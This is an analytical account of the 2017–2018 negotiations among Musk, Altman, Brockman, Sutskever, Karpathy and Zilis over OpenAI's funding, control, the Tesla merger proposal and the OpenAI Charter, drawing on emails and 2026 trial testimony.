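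The technology site 3DTested prints more of the passage. Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": their ability to choose, and "the economics". In the email of 20 September, he and Sutskever presented money as the reason they had almost accepted Musk's control, but for Brockman, at least, it was also a reason to refuse. He therefore had a personal stake in opposing Musk, though this doesn't weaken the argument about dictatorship.

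The longest published extracts date from 6 November. In October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They considered the terms but didn't accept them. The same month, Musk told a co-founder of Neuralink that he was welcome to recruit from OpenAI. Musk had also begun to press for a merger with Tesla.

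Musk's filing quotes Brockman's conclusion, after breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp". OpenAI's fuller text continues, "honestly we also want to get back to work". OpenAI says the entry ends by ranking three options: a B-corp with an appropriate control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to do their own thing. This context makes the quotation less emphatic, but the B-corp was still their first choice.

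The filing also quotes Brockman's decision that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". This helps OpenAI more than Musk, because Brockman was trying to avoid a promise he might break. Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified he had never made one.

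OpenAI has a harder time explaining another passage, in which Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting the for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI replies that they had shared their preference with Musk and his staff. They may have told him that they preferred a B-corp, but Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI offers no message in which anyone told Musk that. The judge found that the entries could be read in more than one way, and that one reading would support Musk's fraud claim.

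In the published entries from the negotiation, Brockman writes about Musk, money and whether he and his colleagues were being honest, but doesn't mention DeepMind or Google. On 6 November he worries that Musk might compete with them by starting his own AGI project at Tesla. However, lawyers chose these extracts from hundreds of pages, and undated notes about "race dynamics vs Demis + brain", probably also Brockman's, suggest that he did think about the rivalry in private.

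Brockman used Musk's beliefs about AGI to question his behaviour. Zilis had told him that Musk wouldn't risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

When they met that month, Musk was friendlier than Brockman had feared. He complained that he hadn't expected to supply 70% of the cash, that Bill Gates hadn't even stopped by the office, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. But he told them to go ahead and try, and offered to accept a lesser title if that would help them attract someone. After the meeting, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt", which became the most damaging line Musk's lawyers quoted. He and Sutskever left Musk on the board and set out to raise the money as a nonprofit.

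## January and February 2018: "certain failure" and the Tesla proposal

On 31 January 2018, while Brockman and Sutskever were looking for donors, Andrej Karpathy emailed Musk a chart. Karpathy had left OpenAI for Tesla seven months earlier. ICLR, a leading deep learning conference, had just announced its accepted papers, and someone had plotted the submissions by institution. Google had submitted 83 papers, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had each submitted between 20 and 30. Karpathy called it "an interesting snapshot of where all the action is today".

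Musk forwarded the email to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman 42 minutes later, according to the timestamps in *OpenAI Email Archives*. He wrote that "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without "immediate and dramatic action", everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

### Counting papers

Karpathy had warned Musk that the count was "an imperfect measure", because some companies might not make publishing a priority, though he still found it "indicative". It mostly reflected size, since it included rejected papers and so measured how much each institution had tried to publish rather than how good the work was. The four universities together submitted between 80 and 120 papers, about as many as Google or more, but nobody in the correspondence expressed concern that Stanford was about to build AGI.

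Karpathy's email gives no number for OpenAI. OpenAI's 2017 tax return, which The Verge lists among the exhibits, reports 99 employees. To match Google's 83 papers, OpenAI would have had to submit more than four for every five employees, including office staff.

Brockman replied that evening, telling Musk that OpenAI didn't encourage people to write papers, so acceptances weren't "a measure we optimize". He expected OpenAI to have the field's best ratio of accepted papers to people submitting them. He evidently hadn't calculated it, although Karpathy had linked to the data. Such a ratio tends to favour a small laboratory with a few excellent researchers.

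Brockman preferred to compare working systems. He counted two major demonstrations in the past five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota player. This was generous to OpenAI, whose program still played only one-on-one. He also named eight research breakthroughs that specialists admired. DeepMind had made two of them and OpenAI none, though the people behind another three had since joined OpenAI. "We benchmark well on this axis," he concluded. His list was good evidence that OpenAI had hired well, but OpenAI's own results were still behind DeepMind's.

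So the chart couldn't show that failure was "certain", nor could Brockman's reply show that OpenAI was keeping up. Musk had been saying since December 2016 that OpenAI wasn't on a path to catch DeepMind, and the chart probably confirmed what he already believed. He also told the founders that he'd had trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months because he wasn't happy with how they had managed things.

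His email also ruled out their plan for an ICO (raising money by selling a new digital currency). He could think of only two paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and perhaps both. Expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and adding "highly credible people" to its board, which he considered very weak. If they didn't fix things, he would cut his involvement to near zero and publicly reduce his association with OpenAI.

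### Brockman's plan

Brockman agreed "completely" that OpenAI had to change course, and chose to expand it. Over the next three years, he wrote, it had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team. He wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020. In July 2017, Sutskever had planned for only 200 by January 2020.

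He didn't say what any of this would cost. In 2016 OpenAI had offered new researchers $300,000 a year, including the target bonus. At that rate, 100 people would cost $30 million a year, nearly all of the roughly $33 million OpenAI took in during 2017. For 900 people, the cost would be $270 million a year, about eight times OpenAI's 2017 income. Not everyone would earn a researcher's salary, but the data centre and hardware would add to the total.

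Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Those people had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing, which was awkward for a plan that depended on donations. Brockman nevertheless wrote that OpenAI should "Try our best to remain a non-profit", because its duty should be to humanity. He deliberately stopped short of promising this, having decided against such a promise in his journal in November. He also mentioned in the email that Altman was designing another way to raise funds.

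He thought OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that its mission would "increasingly be a superpower as AGI grows near". In practice this meant that researchers would want to work there and governments would trust its advice. Brockman gave some support to the claim about researchers when he wrote that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay, so those who left seem not to have objected to the mission. But it also meant that richer rivals such as Google could hire them away by paying more.

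The software plan had a similar weakness. Brockman called self-play "a credible path" and wrote that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. But AlphaGo was DeepMind's program, so its success also showed that DeepMind already knew how to use self-play, and DeepMind had more computers.

### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

Brockman wrote that to keep the moral high ground, OpenAI had to put more effort into safety, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". He may have been thinking of DeepMind's ethics board, but he didn't name any institution. He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI wanted to build safe AGI but would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to do so.

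He summed this up as a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. For OpenAI in 2018, "red" meant letting Google win. Scott Alexander had argued in the essay Hassabis sent in 2016 that rule by Google would be far less bad than extinction, and Brockman was now telling Musk much the same thing. Given what Musk said about Larry Page, he was less likely to see rule by Google and extinction as separate outcomes.

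It is hard to tell how far Brockman would have acted on this. He listed it among ways for OpenAI to keep its best tool, as an outlook it needed to "communicate", so he was thinking partly of its reputation. He didn't say how close a race would have to be before OpenAI dropped out, or who would decide. DeepMind would see a laboratory that triples its staff every year and builds its own chips as a competitor going as fast as it could.

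Brockman partly avoided this difficulty by predicting that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he was right, OpenAI wouldn't have to choose between being careful and quick. He offered no evidence, and OpenAI's safety team was less than two years old.

### Karpathy's figures

Musk had also asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. Karpathy answered just before midnight, an hour after Brockman, and this time didn't mention papers as a measure of progress. "Working at the cutting edge of AI is unfortunately expensive," he began. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, not counting computing power, and said they might now be about $500 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016 and could afford DeepMind even if the lab earned nothing.

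These were rough estimates from outside DeepMind. Set beside OpenAI's tax return, and the budget that OpenAI says Musk offered it under Tesla, they look like this:

| | Amount | Multiple of OpenAI's 2017 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, 2017 | $33 million | 1 |
| DeepMind's expenses, 2016 | $250 million | 8 |
| DeepMind's expenses, early 2018 | $500 million | 15 |
| First-year budget offered under Tesla | $1 billion | 30 |
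| Alphabet's profit, 2016 | $20 billion | 600 |

DeepMind would have cost Alphabet 2.5% of its profit. Alphabet earned as much as OpenAI's whole annual revenue in less than 15 hours.

Karpathy concluded that OpenAI was "burning cash" and that its funding model couldn't reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. But OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly. It had grown two and a half times in a year, from about $13 million, and three more years at that pace would have brought it to around $540 million, slightly above his guess for DeepMind. DeepMind would have grown too, though, and few charities can keep multiplying their donations like that. Musk had also supplied perhaps half of the 2017 total, and he was threatening to leave.

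### Why open research might help Google

Karpathy strongly suspected that computing power was "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" to reach AGI. He wrote that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computers, data and infrastructure. Sutskever had made a similar argument in July 2017, when he asked for more GPUs. Karpathy also wrote that anyone could "almost immediately" rebuild a published advance, but that an algorithm was "inert" without the scale to make it powerful. A laboratory that couldn't compete but kept publishing might therefore "be making things worse" by helping Google for free.

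He had a good example available, whether or not he was thinking of it, in DeepMind's use of OpenAI's algorithm for its simulated runners.

But this argument undercuts the chart he had sent that afternoon. If other laboratories can quickly copy whatever appears in a paper, then OpenAI could benefit from all 83 of Google's papers. Google gained more from the exchange of research only because it could run the best ideas at a larger scale. Its advantage was in computers and money, which a count of papers measures poorly.

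Karpathy also moved quickly from the problem to the remedy he favoured, without discussing two alternatives. If publishing helped Google, OpenAI could have published less, as Sutskever had expected it to do eventually. That would have made it somewhat less attractive to researchers, but it wouldn't have required a new owner. OpenAI could also have concentrated on safety research, which it would have wanted Google to copy.

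He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and expected the current team to attract a lot of investment. But he objected that building a product from scratch would "steal focus from AI research" and take a long time, that the company might still not reach Google's scale, and that investors might push it in the wrong directions.

### Tesla as the cash cow

Karpathy thought the "most promising option" was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". In his rocket analogy, Tesla had already built the first stage: the Model 3's supply chain, onboard computer and permanent internet connection. OpenAI's expertise could speed up the second stage, full self-driving based on training neural networks at large scale. With a working system in two or three years, Tesla could sell a lot of cars and trucks and use the money to pay for AI research. He couldn't see anything else that might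 reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

Full self-driving is also a product, so his first objection to a for-profit OpenAI applies here too. OpenAI's researchers would have spent the first few years on cars, and the cars would have paid for AGI only if that work succeeded. Karpathy would have answered that Tesla already had factories and customers, so nobody would be starting from nothing. It did, but it also lost about $2 billion in 2017. Tesla needed OpenAI's help to get the self-driving system working, and only then could it become a cash cow.

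OpenAI had already helped Tesla on a small scale. In early 2017, OpenAI says, Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and their colleague Scott Gray spent a good deal of time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy. The episode supports Karpathy's view that OpenAI's people could be useful to Tesla, but it also suggests that OpenAI was likely to give more help than it received. By January 2018 Karpathy was running the group at Tesla that stood to benefit, though his reasoning about cost doesn't depend on who employed him.

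The only other possible partners he named were Apple and Amazon, each with a question mark. He thought attaching OpenAI to either would fail because of "incompatible company DNA". He didn't mention Microsoft, which had offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016 and, unlike Tesla, didn't need to finish developing a car before it could fund OpenAI.

Musk forwarded the letter to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 the next morning. "Andrej is exactly right," he wrote. He called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", but said its chance of becoming a counterweight was still "small. It just isn't zero". Fourteen hours earlier, he had still considered expanding OpenAI a possible path. Brockman had argued for expansion in the meantime, but Musk didn't respond to his argument in the note.

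### The same lead, opposite conclusions

In its heading for the exchange, OpenAI writes that Musk told the founders they faced certain failure unless they merged into Tesla. This combines his "certain failure" email, which doesn't propose a merger, with the message he sent the next morning. Musk had already proposed the merger before he sent either email. OpenAI says he suggested it after the talks of autumn 2017 broke down, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially. According to Techzine, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Zilis testified in 2026 that Musk wanted OpenAI to become a Tesla subsidiary and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

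OpenAI doesn't quote a message in which Musk promised the billion dollars. His billion-dollar pledge of 2015 had fallen far short, so the founders had some reason to doubt the offer.

The Verge (2026), reporting on Zilis's testimony, describes an email in which she brainstormed solutions for Musk, three of which involved building AGI at Tesla. One was to make OpenAI a public benefit corporation owned by Tesla, and another was to recruit Altman as an "anchor" for Tesla's AI work. Zilis told the jury that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around the end of 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Her list also included hiring DeepMind's Demis Hassabis: "Find a way to get Demis. Seriously". She considered Hassabis "just amoral" rather than immoral, and thought that spending time around Musk might force him to think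 about humanity more.

Everyone in these exchanges accepted that Google was far ahead and that OpenAI needed much more money. Musk concluded that OpenAI should join Tesla, the one company he thought could raise enough. Brockman and Sutskever had told him in September that the danger of a DeepMind dictatorship was a reason not to give anyone sole control, including him. If they were right, Google's lead made independence more important, because a laboratory inside Tesla would only replace one company's control with another's. The disagreement was about whether OpenAI could survive on its own. If it couldn't, its independence would matter little, and joining Tesla might at least give Google a powerful rival.

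Under the Tesla plan, OpenAI would have belonged to a company of which Musk was chairman, chief executive and largest shareholder. He would have had less power in one respect than under the deal he had sought in September, because Tesla was a public company, mostly owned by other people, and its board could in principle have dismissed him. But the other shareholders had invested in a carmaker and expected a return. Brockman and Sutskever had already raised this problem in September when discussing the purchase of a chip company through Tesla, and moving the whole laboratory there would have made it much worse.

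Musk's own estimate of the odds made his offer harder to accept, because the others would be certain to lose control of OpenAI in return for what he called a small chance of balancing Google. OpenAI explains the refusal more simply, saying that its team didn't want to work at Tesla.

### "If someone doesn't slow Demis down"

By mid-February Musk had told the others he was leaving. On the 16th, Zilis texted him asking whether she should "stay close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", or begin to separate herself. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, but said he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected more to follow without being asked. The texts became Exhibit 761, and *How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk’s OpenAI Insider* gives their date.

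Musk and Zilis discussed whom to recruit. Zilis wrote that Sutskever had been "visibly devastated" after Musk left a video meeting and that there was "some probability" Musk could get him. Musk replied that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he focused on Tesla's AI. On 31 January he had based his forecast on Google's strength. Now he was predicting that OpenAI would fail if he turned his attention elsewhere. He had already decided to do that and was planning to take some of its staff with him, so he could influence whether the forecast came true. He was also still a director of OpenAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that a lawyer questioned him at the trial about his competing loyalties.

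Musk testified that he had kept Zilis close because he "wanted to know what's going on". She described the period as a "weird half-breakup".

Zilis then wrote that she saw a very low probability of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and called slowing Hassabis the only "nonnegotiable net good action" she could see. She told Musk that he didn't realise how much he could influence Hassabis directly "or otherwise slow him down". She said she wasn't a malicious person, but it felt "fundamentally irresponsible" not to find a way to slow Hassabis or alter his path. Musk answered, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way," and suggested they talk by phone.

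Nearly everything the founders had written about DeepMind since 2015 concerned catching up with it. Slowing DeepMind down was a different strategy, with an obvious appeal to anyone who feared a race. It would leave everyone more time to make AGI safe, whereas a new competitor would give DeepMind a reason to hurry. But it was hard to see how to do it, and Zilis didn't say in the published texts whether she meant persuasion, hiring away DeepMind's staff or something else. Her assurance about malice suggests that she knew how the request might sound.

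Musk had reason to doubt that he could slow Hassabis down. He had tried to influence DeepMind as an investor, as a would-be buyer and as host of its ethics board, but none of this had stopped the sale to Google or visibly slowed the research. Slowing Hassabis wouldn't have been enough anyway, because he didn't run Google Brain, which by Sutskever's account had most of the computers.

### The staff meeting

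On 20 February Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting in its office. According to OpenAI, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, which he believed was the only organization that could obtain that much money.

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had first joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, attended the meeting with 50 or 60 others. Eight years later, as OpenAI's "chief futurist", he described it to the jury. Musk explained that he had a conflict of interest because Tesla would be competing with OpenAI for engineers, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk also talked about what might happen if DeepMind reached AGI first. "It sounded like he wanted to race toward AGI," Achiam testified, according to Lopatto's courtroom notes (2026).

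Piedmont Exedra reports that several members of the safety staff asked about the implications of such a race. Achiam told Musk it was an "unsafe proposition", because so little was known about AGI that it would be reckless to build it without first making sure it was safe. Achiam testified that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

Musk denied this in his testimony. He conceded that he might have said something like "don't be a jackass" in a friendly way, according to AIChief. Musk's lawyer suggested to Achiam that Musk had been trying to push him out of his comfort zone. "I think he was just upset that he had been challenged," Achiam replied, as quoted in 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese article about Achiam's departure from OpenAI that July. Achiam also testified, according to the article, that he had sold at least $10 million of OpenAI stock and still held tens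 of millions of dollars' worth, which gave him a financial interest in the outcome.

Some physical evidence supports his version. At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small golden statue of the back half of a donkey, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". David Luan presented it with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The judge didn't want the statue as an exhibit but had lawyers read the inscription aloud for the press, according to The Verge (2026). The inscription makes little sense unless someone had recently called Achiam a jackass in connection with safety, but it doesn't show whether Musk meant the word kindly.

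Achiam's objection was close to what Brockman had written three weeks earlier. Musk was worried about who would control AGI, while Achiam worried that it might not be controllable at all. Someone with Musk's fear might reasonably accept a more dangerous race if it stopped Google from winning. But Musk thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, and a serious attempt could make Google hurry even if it failed. Achiam's argument also applied to OpenAI, whose staff had applauded him, because it was competing in the same race and planning its own data centre and chips.

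OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk's exit had raised the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach. Zilis, however, had seen Sutskever devastated. Musk told the staff he was leaving because of a conflict with Tesla, but in November he wrote to Gabe Newell that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's ability to muster the resources to counter Google and DeepMind. Both reasons can be true, since the conflict arose because he had decided to try to counter them at Tesla instead.

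On 25 March Zilis reminded Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and drafted a one-line resignation, effective from 20 February, for him to send to Altman.

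## March to December 2018: Musk's estimate of zero

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, and asked for his thoughts. Musk, who had left the board, replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine". In January Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI should make clear it wouldn't destroy the world to win a race, and the Charter turned that view into a promise. The final text is dated 9 April.

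### The promise to stop competing

*OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces the draft, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". OpenAI intended to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them safely. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years".

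Brockman hadn't said in January how close a race would have to be before OpenAI dropped out. The Charter now set a threshold, but it was a high one. Even Musk's anxious forecast of February 2016, which gave DeepMind somewhere between 10% and 50% within two to three years, would not have reached it. The Charter still didn't say who would make the estimate. A laboratory close to AGI might well keep quiet about it, so OpenAI would have had to guess. If it followed Musk's advice to overestimate competitors, it would stand down too early. It could also easily justify an estimate just below the threshold, such as 45%, if it wanted to keep going.

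OpenAI also wrote in the draft that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because safety and policy advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. This can be reconciled with its promise to help a rival, since OpenAI would compete only until the rival was close to succeeding, and a leading laboratory would have more help to offer than a weak one. But until then, staying at the cutting edge would add to the pressure on everyone else. The promise is also least clear in a close race, which was what OpenAI feared. If OpenAI and DeepMind both had a better-than-even chance of success, neither would obviously be ahead, and OpenAI could decide that others should assist it.

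OpenAI restated the promise in March 2019, in a draft post announcing its capped-profit company. It described itself as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if its investors got nothing. Merging goes further than assisting, but "willing" is weaker than "commit", and OpenAI didn't specify in the post what would trigger a merger.

### Could DeepMind have qualified?

The founders thought Google was well ahead of everyone, so DeepMind and Google Brain were the projects most likely to trigger the clause. No one applies it to either project in the published messages. Any answer about DeepMind therefore has to be inferred from what the founders wrote on other occasions.

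DeepMind could probably have counted as "safety-conscious", given Hassabis's warning to Musk in 2016 and the oversight its founders had demanded from Google. But Brockman may have had DeepMind in mind when he wrote about a safety "fig leaf" in January.

"Value-aligned" was a harder test. OpenAI didn't define the term, but elsewhere in the draft it promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Just over six months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they shared Musk's concern about Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship. If they meant it, helping DeepMind build AGI would have helped bring about what OpenAI existed to prevent. They may have overstated their concern, since they were using Musk's own fear to argue him out of a demand for control. But in his first email about the laboratory, in 2015, Altman had also started by wanting someone other than Google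 to be first.

So DeepMind, as the founders described it, would probably have failed the test. That makes the promise much less generous than it sounds, because it would have excluded the competitor they all considered most likely to win. It is hard to think of another project in 2018 that was close enough to winning for the promise to matter.

A more charitable reading is that the clause was an opening offer. OpenAI expected to work out the specifics in an agreement with the other project, and it could have asked Google to put AGI under independent control in return for OpenAI's help. This would have directly addressed the fear of a dictatorship, and Hassabis had once asked Google for something similar. OpenAI would then have been useful as a bargaining partner even if it never caught up, provided it had enough to offer.

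Musk's "Sounds fine" is odd if he thought the clause covered DeepMind, because he would have been approving a plan to hand OpenAI's work to Hassabis, the man he most feared. He may have assumed that Hassabis could never qualify. He may also have stopped caring much about what OpenAI promised.

### Rumours from London

In late March, Zilis told Musk that Andrej Karpathy had three candidates lined up for Tesla's AI team and was drafting an announcement, which would follow the "full-stack AI lab" angle she and Musk had discussed. In April, after talking with Altman, she told Musk that OpenAI's program for the full five-player version of Dota was doing better than expected. Its sharp improvement was apparently making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. She also told him that she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Tesla and Neuralink.

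Musk had just left OpenAI because he expected it to fail. If Altman's account was right, some of its staff were growing more worried about succeeding too soon. But Altman had a reason to sound encouraging, because he was about to discuss a new funding structure with Musk.

In July, Zilis sent Musk an email that became Exhibit 819. Most of the items The Verge describes are routine, including OpenAI's next funding round and a public letter about autonomous weapons. She also passed on a rumour that some people at DeepMind secretly used Twitter's private messages because they didn't trust Hassabis "not to spy on their email and gchat". She wrote that part of the "inner group" also met in a London coffee shop, without their phones, to talk away from him.

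Zilis had heard this "from both Altman and another friend", but they may not have been independent sources. Neither worked at DeepMind as far as the email shows, and both could have heard the story from the same person. Altman ran a competing laboratory. Zilis had told Musk in February that slowing Hassabis down was the only clearly good action she could see, so she was unlikely to be sceptical. The story was at least third-hand when it reached Musk, and nothing in the published documents supports it.

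Even if people did meet in a coffee shop, they may have had less sinister reasons than the rumour suggests. Employees who want to complain about their boss or discuss leaving have good reason to avoid accounts their employer runs. The story is better evidence of how OpenAI's circle saw Hassabis. In 2016 Musk had objected to DeepMind's supposed philosophy, and by 2018 people around him were passing on stories about Hassabis's character. Someone who believed them would have found it even harder to call DeepMind "value-aligned".

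### The letter to Gabe Newell

In November Newell asked Musk to help the Japanese game designer Hideo Kojima tour SpaceX and meet people at OpenAI. *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (Lawler, 2026) reproduces Musk's reply, which became Exhibit 844. Musk agreed to the SpaceX tour but said his involvement with OpenAI was "very limited at this point". He said he still gave some money and heard from Altman every few weeks, but didn't spend time there.

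Musk wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could gather the resources to be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". Tesla had cash flow "on the order of billions of dollars per year" to build hardware, and he hoped it had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

In April, according to Zilis, Newell had been the only member of an informal advisory board at OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman had asked her to join him on it. If he was still advising them, Musk was telling one of OpenAI's few outside advisers that it couldn't achieve its purpose. Musk had no obvious reason to flatter or pressure Newell, so the letter is probably a fair guide to what Musk thought.

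Musk's case for Tesla was about money, but he oversimplified it. A carmaker's cash flow also has to pay for factories and new models, so Tesla couldn't have spent most of those billions on competing with Google. Musk's aim was also modest. He wanted Tesla to be strong enough that Google couldn't ignore it, and he gave it only a small chance of getting there.

### The exchange of 26 December

On 17 December Altman sent Musk an update. OpenAI planned a final Dota tournament against any professional team that wanted to play, and demonstrations of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. It was making fast progress on language, and he hoped that within a year its models could write short stories and hold a good conversation. He was also arranging to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, even though it was founded to keep Google from being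 first. Altman thought OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied "Sounds good" and suggested meeting on Wednesday the 19th.

A week after that date, Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman, copying Altman and Zilis, under the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". He wrote that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0%. "Not 1%," he added. "I wish it were otherwise." He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote.

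Musk then wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands and linked to the article on AlphaZero. The program was already a year old, so the article was more a reminder of DeepMind's lead than new evidence of it.

Musk compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. He considered Blue Origin "hopelessly behind SpaceX and getting worse" and thought Bezos's ego kept him from seeing this. Musk ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

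Altman asked to meet to discuss raising the percentage. According to The Verge's account of Exhibit 853, he believed OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital it needed, but wasn't executing quickly enough. "None of us want to be Bezos here!" he wrote.

Musk answered that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google and will only get further behind", and said he was surprised that this wasn't obvious to Altman. "In general, always overestimate competitors," he wrote. "You are doing the opposite." They agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week.

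Altman had conceded to Musk that OpenAI was too slow. They still disagreed about money, partly because Altman compared OpenAI's funding with the cost of its own plans, while Musk compared it with Google's resources. By Musk's measure, two years of funding for a small laboratory meant very little.

Even so, his figure was very high. In January Karpathy had guessed that DeepMind spent about $500 million a year, not counting computing power. Even $2 billion a year would have been four times Karpathy's guess and about sixty times OpenAI's 2017 revenue. Musk was presumably also counting Google Brain and Google's data centres. His figure was also about what he had told Newell Tesla already had.

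The Blue Origin comparison doesn't fit Musk's emphasis on money very well. Bezos had said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund the company. If Blue Origin was still hopelessly behind despite that money, its problem was execution. SpaceX's own history also weakens the argument that laggards can't recover, since it began far behind Boeing and Lockheed Martin and overtook them.

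Musk's rule about competitors was also convenient for him. Altman does not mention DeepMind in the lines The Verge quotes, so Musk was inferring from Altman's optimism about OpenAI that Altman underrated DeepMind. Musk had told OpenAI's staff in February that Tesla would compete with them for engineers, so by his own rule he should have been overestimating OpenAI.

### "Without a dramatic change"

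Musk's estimate of zero applied only if OpenAI didn't change dramatically. Its overall chance of becoming relevant was therefore the chance that it would change, multiplied by the chance that it would be relevant if it did, and Musk gave neither number. What he wrote is consistent with an overall chance of zero, if he thought such a change was impossible. It is also consistent with 10%, if he thought OpenAI had a 20% chance of finding the billions and speeding up, and a 50% chance of being relevant once it had.

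His letter to Newell is a clue to the second number. Musk thought Tesla, with billions in cash flow, had only a "dark horse chance" of keeping Google honest, so he probably didn't think money would make OpenAI a favourite either.

Musk's main forecast would be refuted only if OpenAI went on much as before and became relevant anyway. If it raised billions, neither success nor failure would prove him wrong, because he had told it to raise the money but never promised that money would be enough. Altman told Musk in March 2019 that OpenAI was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment, so the situation Musk described may not have lasted long enough to test his forecast.

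Musk's claim that several hundred million wouldn't be enough was easier to disprove. OpenAI could have proved him wrong by becoming relevant on that much, or on billions that arrived years later. But he didn't say how soon "immediately" was or how large a change had to be to count as "dramatic", so his defenders would have a lot of room to argue that he was right. In his second email, he made the bolder prediction that OpenAI would "only get further behind". He stated no condition, though he may have expected Altman to assume that the one in his first email still applied. Taken as written, the prediction fails if OpenAI narrows the gap at all.

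Relevance is also a low standard. OpenAI could meet it without building AGI before Google, perhaps by producing results that DeepMind had to respond to or by giving researchers and governments a serious alternative. It could do that for decades and never lead. Since any laboratory that built AGI first would be relevant, giving OpenAI no chance of relevance was harsher than giving it no chance of winning. OpenAI could also prove Musk wrong about relevance and still lose the race to Google, which was the outcome he feared.

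Musk's second email suggests that by relevance he meant being "a serious counterweight", a laboratory strong enough to restrain Google. OpenAI could be that without coming first. He can't have meant relevance in the weakest sense, because DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's algorithms in 2017, which made OpenAI slightly relevant to it.

Musk also can't have meant zero literally. If someone gives an event a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. He would also have had nothing to hope for, yet he hoped he was wrong. But the difference between zero and slightly more than zero mattered to him. In February he had backed Tesla because its chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero.

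### February or December?

In a March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that Musk left "saying that our probability of success was 0". He left in February 2018, but the email containing his estimate of zero is from December 2018. The body of the post quotes only the lines about money from that email. OpenAI reproduced the full email, including the estimate and the date, among the post's numbered exchanges.

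Musk made at least six forecasts about OpenAI or Tesla that year:

| Date in 2018 | Subject | Musk's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | OpenAI beside Google | "certain failure" | Without "immediate and dramatic action" |
| 1 February | Tesla as a counterweight | "small", but not zero | None |
| 16 February | OpenAI as "a serious force" | "little chance" | If Musk focused on Tesla's AI |
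| November | Tesla keeping Google honest | "dark horse chance" | None |
| 26 December | OpenAI's relevance | "0%. Not 1%" | Without "a dramatic change in execution and resources" |
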